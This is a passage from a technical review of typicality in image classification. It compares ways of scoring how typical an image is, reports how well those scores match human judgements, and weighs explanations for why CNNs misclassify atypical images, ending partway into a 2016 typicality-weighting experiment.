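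Experiments of this type also show that people can form a prototype without seeing it, so they can learn what is typical of a category without studying mainly typical examples. According to Macmillan's *Concepts*, learners who have studied only distorted versions of a pattern classify the original better than the versions they studied, and much better than other new patterns.

In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) reviewed similar findings from several fields, including language learning and motor skills. They concluded that varied examples tend to make early learning harder but eventually lead to more general and robust performance.

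The premise of the 2016 paper is therefore half right. Typical examples make a category easier to learn, but the evidence that people cope with unusual members because they learned from typical ones is weak, and Posner and Keele's result suggests the opposite. We can't infer from this how a CNN will behave, because it needs vastly more examples than a person and learns by a different procedure. A typicality weight might help a network for reasons unrelated to human learning, but the analogy with people gives at least as much reason to emphasise varied training images as typical ones.

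### Scores that measure closeness to other images

Most machine scores for typicality start from an image's features, the numbers that a trained network computes for it in one of its later layers. An image with 4,096 features can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where images with similar features lie close together. Below, f(x) stands for the features of image x.

The simplest score is the distance to the class mean. If μ is the average of the features of all the training images in a category, then

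distance(x) = ‖f(x) − μ‖

and a short distance means a typical image. Some researchers use the angle between f(x) and μ instead of the distance. This score is a direct translation of prototype theory, with the class mean as the prototype. Pino and colleagues modify it in two ways. They give each feature j a weight ω_j for its relevance to the category, so the distance becomes Σ_j |ω_j| × |f_j − μ_j|. They also compute the mean from typical members only, so they need some other way of deciding beforehand which members those are.

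Nearest-neighbour density corresponds to exemplar theory. A common version takes the average distance from an image to its ten or so nearest neighbours in the same category, and a short average means that the image lies where members are plentiful. A smoother version, kernel density, counts every member but gives more weight to the near ones:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ_i exp( −‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / 2h² )

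Here x_1 to x_n are the training images in the category, and the researcher chooses h to set how quickly a member's influence fades with distance. (A constant that makes the total equal to 1 is left out, since it doesn't affect the ranking.)

Typicality scores based on the class mean and on nearest neighbours can differ when a category has several common forms. If a collection contains only desk lamps and floor lamps, the mean may fall between the two groups, where there are no lamps. An odd hybrid would then score as highly typical by distance to the mean but atypical by distance to its nearest neighbours. According to the essay *Conceptual Organization*, experiments with people tend to favour the exemplar view, in which people compare an item with remembered members of the category.

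Saleh and colleagues used a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns the region occupied by one set of images without any counterexamples. With the usual Gaussian kernel, its score is

score(x) = Σ_i α_i exp( −‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / 2h² ) − ρ

This score is like kernel density, but fitting gives each training image its own weight α_i and sets a threshold ρ so that roughly a chosen share of the training images, say 5%, score below zero. Most of the weights are usually zero, and the images with nonzero weights lie on the edge of the region where the score is positive, or outside it. The score is therefore better at separating the bulk of a category from its outliers than at ranking images within the bulk. At one extreme setting, all the images have equal nonzero weights, and the score becomes kernel density minus a constant.

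Saleh and colleagues fitted a general version of these models to the training images of all categories together, to estimate how common an image's appearance is overall, and a class-specific version to each category separately. A car with a mast and a hull might score as typical under the general model, because many boats have them, but as atypical under the class-specific model for cars. The researchers call these scores external because they compute them from different features than the classifier uses. They compute each image's score once, before training, so it stays the same throughout.

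### Scores that measure a classifier's response

Internal scores come from the classifier's own output. The most common is the softmax probability of the correct category, which also determines the training loss. Using it as a typicality score assumes that the network responds most strongly to the best examples of a category. If the score is recomputed during training, an image's typicality can change as the network does.

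Prediction entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the categories:

entropy = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories have equal probability, so low entropy counts as typical. Entropy doesn't depend on the image's label. An ordinary boat mislabelled "car" would therefore usually count as typical by entropy, but very atypical by its softmax probability for "car", which would be close to zero.

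Saleh and colleagues' entropy score uses only one term of the entropy sum, −p log p, where p is the probability of the category of interest. This term is about 0.01 when p is 0.99, peaks at 0.37 when p is 0.37, and falls to 0.007 when p is 0.001. The score is therefore close to zero both for images the network confidently classifies correctly and for those it confidently misclassifies, although the second group probably includes some of the most atypical images in the collection.

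### When confidence and density disagree

A small example shows how far these scores can diverge. Suppose a classifier has two categories, cars and boats, and uses only two features. The cars form a round cloud centred on the point (1, 0) and the boats form an identical cloud centred on (−1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The score for car is the first feature, x₁, and the score for boat is −x₁. The softmax probability of car is then

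p(car) = exp(x₁) / ( exp(x₁) + exp(−x₁) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−2x₁) )

If cars and boats are equally common, no classifier can do better on these two clouds than one whose decision boundary is the line x₁ = 0. The density of cars at a distance d from their centre is exp(−d²/2) times the density at the centre. The table compares four cars and gives both densities as a share of the peak density of cars.

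| Car | Position | Probability of car | Distance to boundary | Distance to class mean | Density of cars | Density of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Extreme | (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 4 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Furry | (1, 3) | 0.88 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Boat-like | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The classifier is most confident about the extreme car, even though this car lies three standard deviations from the average one, in a region where cars are about 90 times rarer than at the centre. Like a caricature, the extreme car exaggerates what distinguishes a car from a boat. The furry car is just as rare, but its fur doesn't help to tell the two categories apart, so the classifier is exactly as confident about it as about the average car.

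The boat-like car has the lowest confidence of the four but the second-highest density of cars, because the car and boat clouds overlap. It has the highest general density, since boats are also common in that region. The most typical image can therefore differ between general and class-specific density scores.

Weighting by softmax probability would emphasise the extreme car, while weighting by class density would almost remove it from training. Real networks have many more features, and their image clusters are not round, so the disagreement may be smaller or larger. But ordinary classifier training does not force confidence to fall as an image moves away from the centre of its category.

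### Five scores and their disagreements

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five scores for ranking the same images from "well-represented" to outlier. They chose not to define typicality in advance.

| Score | What the researchers compute | Well-represented images have |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | The smallest change to the pixels they can find that changes the predicted category | A large value |
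| Holdout retraining | The change in a network's output after further training on other images | A small value |
| Ensemble agreement | The average difference between the outputs of many networks | A small value |
| Confidence | The highest probability in each network's output, averaged over the networks | A large value |
| Private training | The strongest privacy setting at which networks reliably classify the image correctly | A strong setting |

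Adversarial distance approximates an image's margin. For holdout retraining, the researchers train a network on a set of images that includes the one being scored, fine-tune it on a separate set, and compare its outputs for that image before and after fine-tuning. The output for a well-represented image should hardly change, because the second set contains many similar images. For ensemble agreement, they train networks of different sizes on different parts of the data and measure how closely their outputs for an image agree. A well-represented image should be easy for all of the networks, so their outputs should be similar.

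Private training uses differential privacy, which limits each training image's influence and adds random noise, so the finished network is almost the same with or without any particular training image. Such a network can't memorise rare images. The researchers train a series of networks with increasing privacy. If the networks trained with heavy noise still classify an image correctly, it must resemble many others.

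Carlini and colleagues tested the five scores on two collections of small grey images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), and two of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The scores correlated strongly with one another, which they take as a sign that being well represented is a measurable property. The correlation is weaker evidence that the scores measure density, because all five depend on how trained classifiers behave and none directly measures how many similar images surround a given one. The extreme car in the example above would score well on both confidence and adversarial distance, and a strong correlation between those two scores would not show that it is rare.

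Some images also score high on one measure and low on another, for recognisable reasons. Networks classify handwritten 1s with very high confidence, but these images have a small adversarial distance because a small change can turn them into another digit. Carlini and colleagues found "memorized exceptions" by looking for images with high confidence and agreement but low scores on the other measures. Among the pictures labelled "shirt" in Fashion-MNIST, these included some that look like dresses or shorts. The networks had presumably learned these images one by one, so some very unusual shirts would count as typical if typicality were measured by confidence alone.

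Another group scored well on everything except private training. In MNIST it included every 1 drawn with serifs. Carlini and colleagues call such groups "uncommon submodes", meaning legitimate but rare variants of a category. A researcher who wants a network to handle atypical images would probably want to keep the serif 1s and discard many of the dress-like shirts, and no single one of the five scores makes that distinction. (Carlini and colleagues also trained networks on images selected by these scores, which belongs with the other selection experiments.)

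### How well the scores match people's judgements

In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) reported that networks can predict people's typicality ratings. Saleh and colleagues based their internal scores on this result. There was some reason to expect networks to predict the ratings badly, because CNNs train on labels, and in earlier experiments people who learned to predict category labels were less likely to form prototypes than people who learned to predict missing features. But those experiments involved two categories. With 1,000 categories there are 499,500 pairs to tell apart, so learning one prototype for each category might be easier than learning what distinguishes each pair.

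Lake and colleagues chose eight ImageNet categories and found 16 new images of each through Google, all showing a single large object from a standard view. Thirty people rated how well each image fitted their idea of the category. Their ratings were very consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between random halves of the group. The table gives the rank correlation between the human ratings and the softmax probability of the correct category. The last column is for a classifier that uses older, hand-designed image features.

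| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
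| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The averages show that CNNs capture a good deal of human typicality judgement without any training on typicality ratings. The figures for single categories are much less certain. With only 16 images, AlexNet's correlation of 0.21 for teapots is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so it may agree with human ratings more than that figure suggests. GoogLeNet was the best classifier of the three, but its typicality scores matched human ratings no better than those of the other two.

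Some of the mismatches have plausible explanations. People rated a yellow banana without spots as more typical than a greenish plantain or a spotted banana, while OverFeat scored all three about equally. Most real bananas are imperfect, so people may have been comparing the pictures with an ideal instead of an average. People also rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, and OverFeat ranked them the other way round, perhaps because ImageNet's training set has oddly few bed pillows. A network's typicality scores depend on its training images, which may differ from what people see at home.

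Lake and colleagues also tried a class-mean score, based on the angle between an image's features and the average features of 1,300 training images. On these pictures, the score from the top layer of OverFeat and AlexNet correlated with people's typicality judgements as well as the softmax probability did, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation improved steadily with layer depth. The two scores could still disagree about particular images, even with the same correlation with people's judgements.

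Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, compared the two approaches on a harder test. They used existing data in which 30 to 33 people saw five images of a category and picked the most and the least typical. Removing sets with doubtful members left 785 categories. They built 15 models by taking features from five vision transformers with different training and applying three scores to each: closeness to the class mean, kernel density and the output of a linear classifier. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched a person's choice of both the most and the least typical image.

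Guessing would be right 5% of the time, because there are 20 ways to make the two choices. Predictions based on the other participants' answers were right 32.75% of the time, which sets a realistic ceiling. The best model, which combined features from an ImageNet classifier with closeness to the class mean, was right 15.3% of the time, a little over a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Its lead over the other models was not consistently significant.

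The linear classifier was clearly the best of the three methods at naming the category, but not at predicting typicality judgements. Inbar and Golan point out that its score keeps rising along the direction that separates one category from the others, so it favours extreme examples, such as the extreme car, over central ones. They also checked whether the 15 models had similar accuracy because their predictions were the same. When they used each model in turn to simulate human answers, only the model that had produced the answers reached the ceiling. The models' typicality predictions therefore differed, and the human data could not show which model was right.

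The ceiling of 32.75% also shows how much people differ when they choose among a few images. Carlini and colleagues found that people disagree mostly about the best examples. In their study, 50 people saw grids of nine images from one category, and some chose the most representative image while others chose the least. Agreement was 80% on the worst image and 27% on the best, compared with 11% for random choice. Human judgement therefore gives less support to weights that depend on picking out the most typical images than to weights that depend on picking out the least typical. But people may agree on the worst image because it is mislabelled, and mislabelled images are bad to train on.

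In the main part of that study, 400 people judged over 100,000 images, and their choices correlated with all five scores. For instance, when people chose the worst handwritten digit from a grid of nine, 25% of their choices were among the lowest tenth by adversarial distance. Random choice would give 10%, and perfect agreement would give about 61%, since some grids contain no image from that tenth.

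Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024), in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, found a much weaker match. They measured how typical different kinds of thing, such as robins, are of 27 broad categories, such as birds, weather and kitchen utensils. For each kind, they averaged the features of at least 20 pictures, in most categories with the backgrounds removed, and scored typicality by how close this average was to the average for the whole category. The best of 14 image networks, a large vision transformer, had a mean rank correlation of 0.146 with human judgements, and AlexNet came close with 0.140. A small language model that used only the names of the things reached 0.429, and combining it with AlexNet gave 0.4995.

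AlexNet's drop from 0.67 in one study to 0.14 in the other probably reflects the task more than the networks. Vemuri and colleagues measured human typicality as the share of 250 people who wrote down an item when given the category name and 30 seconds to list members, rather than through ratings of pictures. That share depends on how familiar a thing is and how easily its name comes to mind, neither of which is visible in a photograph. Members of broad categories such as weather also have little common appearance for a network to average.

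### One word for several quantities

Even people's typicality ratings mix several influences. Hampton (1998) compared how typical people find an item with how likely they are to say that it belongs to the category. The two were closely related, with systematic exceptions. People rated unfamiliar items as less typical than their membership judgements would suggest, and items that only looked like members as more typical.

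An image's typicality also depends on the group it is compared with. *The Features that Drive the Memorability of Objects* (Kramer, 2022) examined whether people remember typical or atypical things better, using 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Photographs that were typical of their own kind, such as squirrels, tended to be more memorable, with a correlation of 0.31. Memorability had no significant relationship with how typical each kind was of a broader category, such as squirrels among animals. A picture can be very typical of squirrels but only moderately typical of animals, so readers can't tell which comparison is meant when a study reports only "typicality".

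Typicality is therefore better understood as several related quantities than as one quantity that each score measures with some error. An image can be close to the average of its category, surrounded by similar images, far from rival categories, easy for a classifier or a good match for a person's ideal. NPMI, the score that Gairola and colleagues used, instead measures how often the objects in a picture appear together. For most ordinary photographs these properties probably coincide, which would explain why the scores correlate. Unusual images such as the furry car, the serif 1 and the dress-like shirt have some of these properties without the others. These are the images that a typicality weight is supposed to treat differently, so two experiments that weight by "typicality" with different scores may be testing different ideas.

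## Theories of why loss minimisation neglects atypical images

### The 2016 hypothesis

Saleh and colleagues attribute the typicality gap to how much each image influences training. A CNN is a discriminative classifier, so it learns to tell categories apart and need not learn what the members of a category have in common. The loss counts an error on an ordinary car as much as the same error on an odd one. Once the network classifies an image correctly, as it usually does with typical images, that image has "little or no impact on the loss function". Images near the decision boundary therefore have most of the influence, and these include some atypical images but not others, such as the furry car.

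This argument could justify opposite remedies. If boundary images have too much influence, extra weight on typical images might help the network learn the category's centre better. Extra weight on atypical images might instead teach it the kinds of variation that boundary images leave out. Saleh and colleagues proposed both as hypotheses, along with a third that emphasises both extremes. The explanation is hard to refute because an improvement under any of the three would seem to support it.

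Saleh and colleagues do not formally define "unstructured loss minimization". If it means only that the loss ignores typicality, it applies to every unweighted loss and can't explain why some models have larger gaps than others. A testable definition would need a typicality score that doesn't depend on the classifier, and a measure of each image's influence on training. The hypothesis could then be that atypical images far from the decision boundary account for a smaller share of the total influence than of the training set, and that raising their share by reweighting images improves accuracy on new atypical images. The improvement would have to be larger than when the same weights are randomly reassigned among the same images. Saleh and colleagues did not measure how influence was distributed across images.

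### The pull of easy and hard images

For softmax cross-entropy, a short calculation gives each image's influence. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises, and its size shows how hard the image pulls on the score. Expanding the logarithm in the formula gives

loss = −s_y + log Σ_j exp(s_j)

If the correct category's score s_y rises slightly, the first term falls by the same amount. The second rises by p times that amount, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct category. The gradient for the correct category's score is therefore

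∂loss/∂s_y = p − 1

The table applies this to an imaginary training set of 10,000 images with two categories.

| Images | p | Gradient | Number of images | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | −0.01 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Near the boundary | 0.55 | −0.45 | 900 | 405 |
| Badly misclassified | 0.02 | −0.98 | 100 | 98 |

One badly misclassified image has as much influence as 98 easy ones, but the 9,000 easy images together have nearly as much as the 100 hard ones. Typical images therefore keep some influence as long as they greatly outnumber the rest. The boundary images supply about two-thirds of the total influence, as Saleh and colleagues would expect. If the easy images later reached a probability of 0.999, their total would fall to 9.

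This formula doesn't include typicality. In the earlier example with two clouds of cars and boats, the furry car and the average car both had a probability of 0.88, so each has a gradient of −0.12. An atypical image that the network gets wrong has a gradient much larger in magnitude than a typical one that it gets right. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't neglect individual atypical images, and if anything it gives more weight to difficult ones.

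But the images' pulls can reinforce or cancel each other. Training updates the last layer's weights by multiplying the gradient by each image's features, so similar images push the weights in similar directions. Suppose the 9,000 easy images all push the same way and the 100 hard ones push in unrelated directions. The combined pull of the hard images is only about √100 × 0.98, or 9.8, compared with 90 for the easy ones. Typical images can therefore dominate through their number and similarity, even when the loss gives each hard image a stronger pull.

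### Four groups at the edge of stability

*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether shared direction matters by following small groups of images through training. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers in steps, and the step size η limits how sharply the loss can curve. In the direction of greatest curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by about 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 200, this factor is −1, so the step overshoots and lands equally far away on the other side. At higher curvatures the overshoot grows. Networks often train close to this limit, known as the edge of stability, and their loss still falls there.

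The main experiment used 10,000 small photographs of cars and trucks and tracked 50 images from each of four groups:

- inliers, which lie close to the average of their category
- boundary images, whose nearest neighbours are about evenly split between the two categories
- atypical inputs, which have the right label but lie far from their category's average
- mislabelled images, which look typical but have the wrong label.

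The researchers made the atypical images by moving typical ones away from the other category's average by three times the difference between the two categories' averages. These atypical images resemble the extreme car in the earlier example.

Kwag and colleagues first used a squared-error loss. When the network reached the edge of stability, they continued training it once with the same step size and once with half that size. Halving the step size moved the network away from the edge for a while. Staying at the edge sped up learning of atypical and mislabelled images and slowed learning of inliers and boundary images. Because atypical and boundary images responded in opposite ways, this supports the 2016 claim that they are different sets.

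Next the researchers moved the atypical inputs the same distance from the average but in random directions, which made them more like the furry car. The advantage largely disappeared, because unusual images had it only if they also pushed the network in a common direction. Under cross-entropy, even the original atypical inputs lost their advantage, because their gradients shrank once the network had learned them. Only the mislabelled images continued to benefit.

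The main network was simple and had no convolutional filters. In a check with a CNN and squared error, both atypical and mislabelled images benefited, but in a residual network (a deeper CNN with connections that skip layers), mainly the mislabelled ones did. With five or ten categories instead of two, atypical images had no advantage. Most of these results also concern the loss on training images. Kwag and colleagues found that staying at the edge could lower the loss on new images far from the average, but that result comes from a single run.

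### Losses that stop at a margin

Correctly classified images stop affecting training under a hinge loss once their margin is large enough, but under cross-entropy their influence shrinks without reaching zero. *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (2025) treats this remaining influence as a defect. Suppose a network with four categories gives the correct one a score of 1 and the others −1. The answer is clearly right, but the loss is 0.34, so training continues to push the scores apart. Cross-entropy can even be lower for a wrong answer than for a right one. If the first category is correct, the scores 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.04, while 0.6, 0.7, 0 and −3.5 give 0.98, even though the second category has the highest score.

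The paper proposes high error margin (HEM) loss, which is related to the hinge loss. Older versions of the hinge loss average an image's errors over all the wrong categories. Late in training most of these errors are zero, so the average becomes tiny before the network has learned the last difficult images. HEM averages only the errors that are above zero and no smaller than the image's average error, so a few remaining mistakes still produce a large loss.

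Across 15 combinations of dataset and network, HEM was on average about one percentage point less accurate than cross-entropy on standard test images, and slightly less accurate on corrupted ones. It was better at separating images of known categories from images of unknown ones in 14 of the 15. When some categories had far fewer training images than others, the two losses were about equally accurate.

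If the small influence of easy images under cross-entropy mattered for accuracy, removing it should have made a larger difference. The results therefore give little support to the idea that correctly classified images have too little influence. But the tests covered corrupted images and unknown categories, not atypical images of known categories. The training settings had also been chosen for cross-entropy, which may have put HEM at a disadvantage. In 2016, Saleh and colleagues got higher accuracy on atypical images with a hinge loss than with cross-entropy, so the choice of loss may matter more for such images.

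### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as a road behind a car, that usually goes with the correct label in the training images but not in all other images. A network could also learn the sheen of car paint and then fail on the furry car. The usual explanation for why networks learn shortcuts is that shortcuts improve predictions on the training images. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why classifiers use them even when another feature always predicts the label correctly.

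One experiment used an artificial dataset of 1,000 training examples, each consisting of 300 numbers. One number always equalled the label, +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10 and had the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy got every training example right. On new examples in which the shortcut had the same sign as the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

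The classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable number because the shortcut is larger. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the reliable number, and cross-entropy training favours classifiers that achieve large margins with small weights. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for a tenth of the training examples, but the classifier can get those right by using the random numbers peculiar to each one. Puli and colleagues proved that this happens when the shortcut is large enough and there are enough random numbers relative to the number of exceptions. It can happen even when the classifier has fewer adjustable numbers than training examples, so it doesn't require excess capacity.

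They then turned to four losses that discourage very large margins, three of their own and one that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2021. These losses push all examples towards about the same margin. The shortcut works against this, because it raises the margin of most examples and lowers the margin of the rest. They tested the losses on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. It was 70.8% with cross-entropy and between 75.9% and 80.5% with the four alternatives.

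A second test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which a model can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the cross-entropy result varied widely between them. Changing the step size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could move that result by more than 20 points, so the training settings are part of the problem.

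A waterbird on land is an atypical image of the context-centred kind, so this is the best evidence here that the loss contributes to the typicality gap. It also contradicts part of the 2016 argument. Puli and colleagues argue that cross-entropy does harm by continuing to enlarge the margins of images the network already classifies correctly, whereas Saleh and colleagues argue that these images have too little influence.

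### Rare subgroups and memorisation

In the shortcut experiment, the classifier memorised the exceptions, but this didn't help it classify new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorising unusual examples is often necessary for good accuracy. The theory treats each category as a mixture of subgroups, such as birds photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subgroups are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A learner may be unable to reliably classify images from a rare subgroup until it has seen at least one of them.

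Some subgroups will appear exactly once in a training set of n images. If such a subgroup makes up about 1/n of all images, learning its label improves accuracy on future members. If it is much rarer, learning the label achieves almost nothing. A single image doesn't reveal which case applies, so the learner has to memorise both kinds to avoid losing the useful ones. Feldman proved that

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

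Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once, and is unrelated to the typicality weight τ. Feldman's example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training images, and the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training images are then the only one from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common categories, a learner that fitted none of these images would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

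To test the theory on photographs, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined an image's memorisation score as the probability that a network classifies the image correctly after training on it, minus the probability if that image is left out of the training set. Because leaving out one image at a time would take far too many training runs, they trained 2,000 networks on random 70% portions of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks trained on it with those that were not.

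About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is small, partly because the memorised group includes mislabelled images as well as atypical ones. Feldman and Zhang found more direct support in 1,641 pairs of images in which the training image strongly affected accuracy on the test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of these, 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image, and the two pictures usually looked alike.

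They also tried a method that needed less computation on another dataset, CIFAR-100, retraining only the last layer of a network for each portion of the data. It failed completely to detect memorised images, which suggests that memorisation happens mostly in earlier layers. The main runs of the 2016 weighting experiment left those layers unchanged, so the network could hardly have learned to memorise more rare images.

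Rarity and atypicality aren't quite the same. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the tail by atypicality, as the examples whose individual details are extreme and don't match the category's common pattern. Some examples in the tail aren't worth learning. According to *APEX* (2026), D'souza and colleagues showed in 2021 that valid atypical examples and noisy ones behave differently during training, and that only the uncertainty about the valid ones can be reduced. A typicality score that captured this difference would help tell useful one-off examples from useless ones, which is the problem Feldman describes.

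Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how memorising exceptions can do harm. They imagine a classifier trained mostly on cows on grass and camels on sand, where the exceptions are animals on the other background. In an artificial version of this task, when the examples had no individual details to memorise, the classifier relied on the background at first, but its errors on the exceptions led it to use the animal instead. When every example had its own random details, the classifier used them to memorise the exceptions. Its loss fell to zero, which left no training signal for learning about the animal.

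Their remedy raises an image's loss if networks that weren't trained on it predict its label incorrectly. On Waterbirds, this increased worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 90.4%.

Both accounts of memorisation can be right. A camel on grass still has a camel's body, so a network that learned the body wouldn't need to memorise the picture. But an animal photographed from a very rare angle may share too little with the other training images for any general rule to cover it. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found that discouraging memorisation can help or hurt accuracy. They gave every training image an extra, random label and checked whether an added layer could predict it from the network's features, which is possible only if the features identify individual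 images. Penalising the network for making this possible raised test accuracy by 1.5 points for a transformer on ImageNet but lowered it for a CNN on CIFAR-100. The networks and datasets both differed, so the comparison doesn't show that CNNs in particular need to memorise. They suspect that the difference depends on how thoroughly the training images sample each part of the data.

### Images missing from the training set

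A simpler explanation is that the training set contains nothing like the atypical test image. In Feldman's numerical example, subgroups with no training image account for about 17% of new images, and a guess among ten categories is wrong 90% of the time. The resulting error of about 15% is the best that any learner could achieve, and it is about twice the 7 points lost by failing to memorise one-off examples. Example weighting can't reduce this error, because images missing from the training set contribute no loss to weight. Real subgroups overlap more than those in Feldman's model, so a network can often classify a new kind of image from its resemblance to others.

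Memorising rare features can also help a model with new examples that combine them, even if the features never occurred together in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved this for a linear model in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. If each of t rare features appeared once in training, the error on a combination of them is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels.

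They then trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on combinations it had never seen, while one that processed the three digits as a single picture did much worse. Missing combinations are a smaller problem for some network designs than for others. An ordinary image classifier resembles the second network because it processes the whole scene at once, but adding digits is a much simpler task than recognising a giraffe beside a toaster.

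### Experiments that would separate the explanations

All four explanations predict low accuracy on atypical images, but they differ on what would change it.

| Explanation | Change to training | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured loss | Weight the same images by typicality | Accuracy on atypical images rises more than with the same weights shuffled |
| Shortcuts | Mix backgrounds among the same objects, leaving out the combinations used in the test | Accuracy on the test combinations rises anyway |
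| Rare subgroups | Remove the few training images of one rare subgroup | Accuracy falls only on test images that depend on them |
| Missing images | Add images of a kind absent from training | Accuracy rises on that kind, while weighting the old images has no such effect |

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states the third prediction explicitly, and the pairs of similar images that Feldman and Zhang found are good evidence for it. The first prediction is the weakest test of its explanation, because typicality weights could also work by reducing the network's reliance on a shortcut or by helping it learn rare subgroups better.

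The right explanation probably depends on the kind of atypical image. Shortcuts fit the context gaps in recent models well, since those models often recognised an object alone but missed it among unusual neighbours. They explain less about failures on an oddly shaped car, unless the network had relied on a simple feature such as texture. Rare subgroups and images missing from the training data are more likely causes of those failures. The atypical test images of 2016 mostly showed strange objects, so the Waterbirds evidence that changing the loss helps may not apply to them.

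## The 2016 experiment that weighted training images by typicality

To test their explanation, Saleh and colleagues weighted training images by typicality and measured how well the resulting networks recognised atypical images. The best weights raised accuracy on those images by 6.3 percentage points after training on ImageNet and by 8.0 points after training on PASCAL. Whether typicality was responsible is less clear, because weights favouring typical images and weights favouring atypical ones both helped.

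### The images and the network

The experiment covered the six categories in the atypical test set. Saleh and colleagues built one training set of 16,153 images by merging related ImageNet categories, and another of 4,950 images from PASCAL. They expected the PASCAL images to be more typical because PASCAL's makers supervised the collection more closely. Objects in ImageNet often appear in unusual poses or with parts hidden or missing. The test sets were the 617 atypical web pictures and 8,570 typical ImageNet pictures described earlier.

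In the main runs, the researchers retrained only AlexNet's last layer, which turns 4,096 features into six scores and has 24,582 parameters. The typicality weights could therefore change how the network combined its existing features but couldn't give it new ones. AlexNet's original training had probably included the ImageNet pictures, since they come from the same collection. It was less likely to have included the PASCAL pictures.

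### Three hypotheses and the weights that test them

Saleh and colleagues tested three hypotheses: that it would help to give extra weight to typical images, to atypical images or to both extremes. The third hypothesis assumes that a classifier must learn both what a category looks like and how much its members can vary. In most runs they multiplied each image's hinge loss by its weight τ, and in a few they used softmax cross-entropy instead of hinge loss.

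The simplest weights were the typicality score T, which runs from 0 to 1, and the atypicality score 1 − T. Most runs used the external scores from one-class SVMs, either general or class-specific. The researchers also tried functions that stretch or compress the differences between images. With exp(T), the most typical image counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least typical. The weights vary much more with −log(T). An image with T = 0.1 has a weight of 2.30, about 22 times the 0.105 of an image with T = 0.9. The results table calls this weight "Log-Typ", although it favours atypical images.

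To emphasise both extremes, they used a polynomial

τ(T) = α(T − μ)^d + β

where μ is the average typicality score in the dataset and d is an even number. An even power makes the result positive on both sides of the average, so weights rise towards either end. The number α controls how steeply they rise, and β is the weight of an image with exactly average typicality. Saleh and colleagues don't report the values they used. The table below is an illustration with μ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and with α set so that the most extreme images have a weight of 1 (α is 3.6, 14.4 and 57.6 for the three degrees).

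| Typicality score | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

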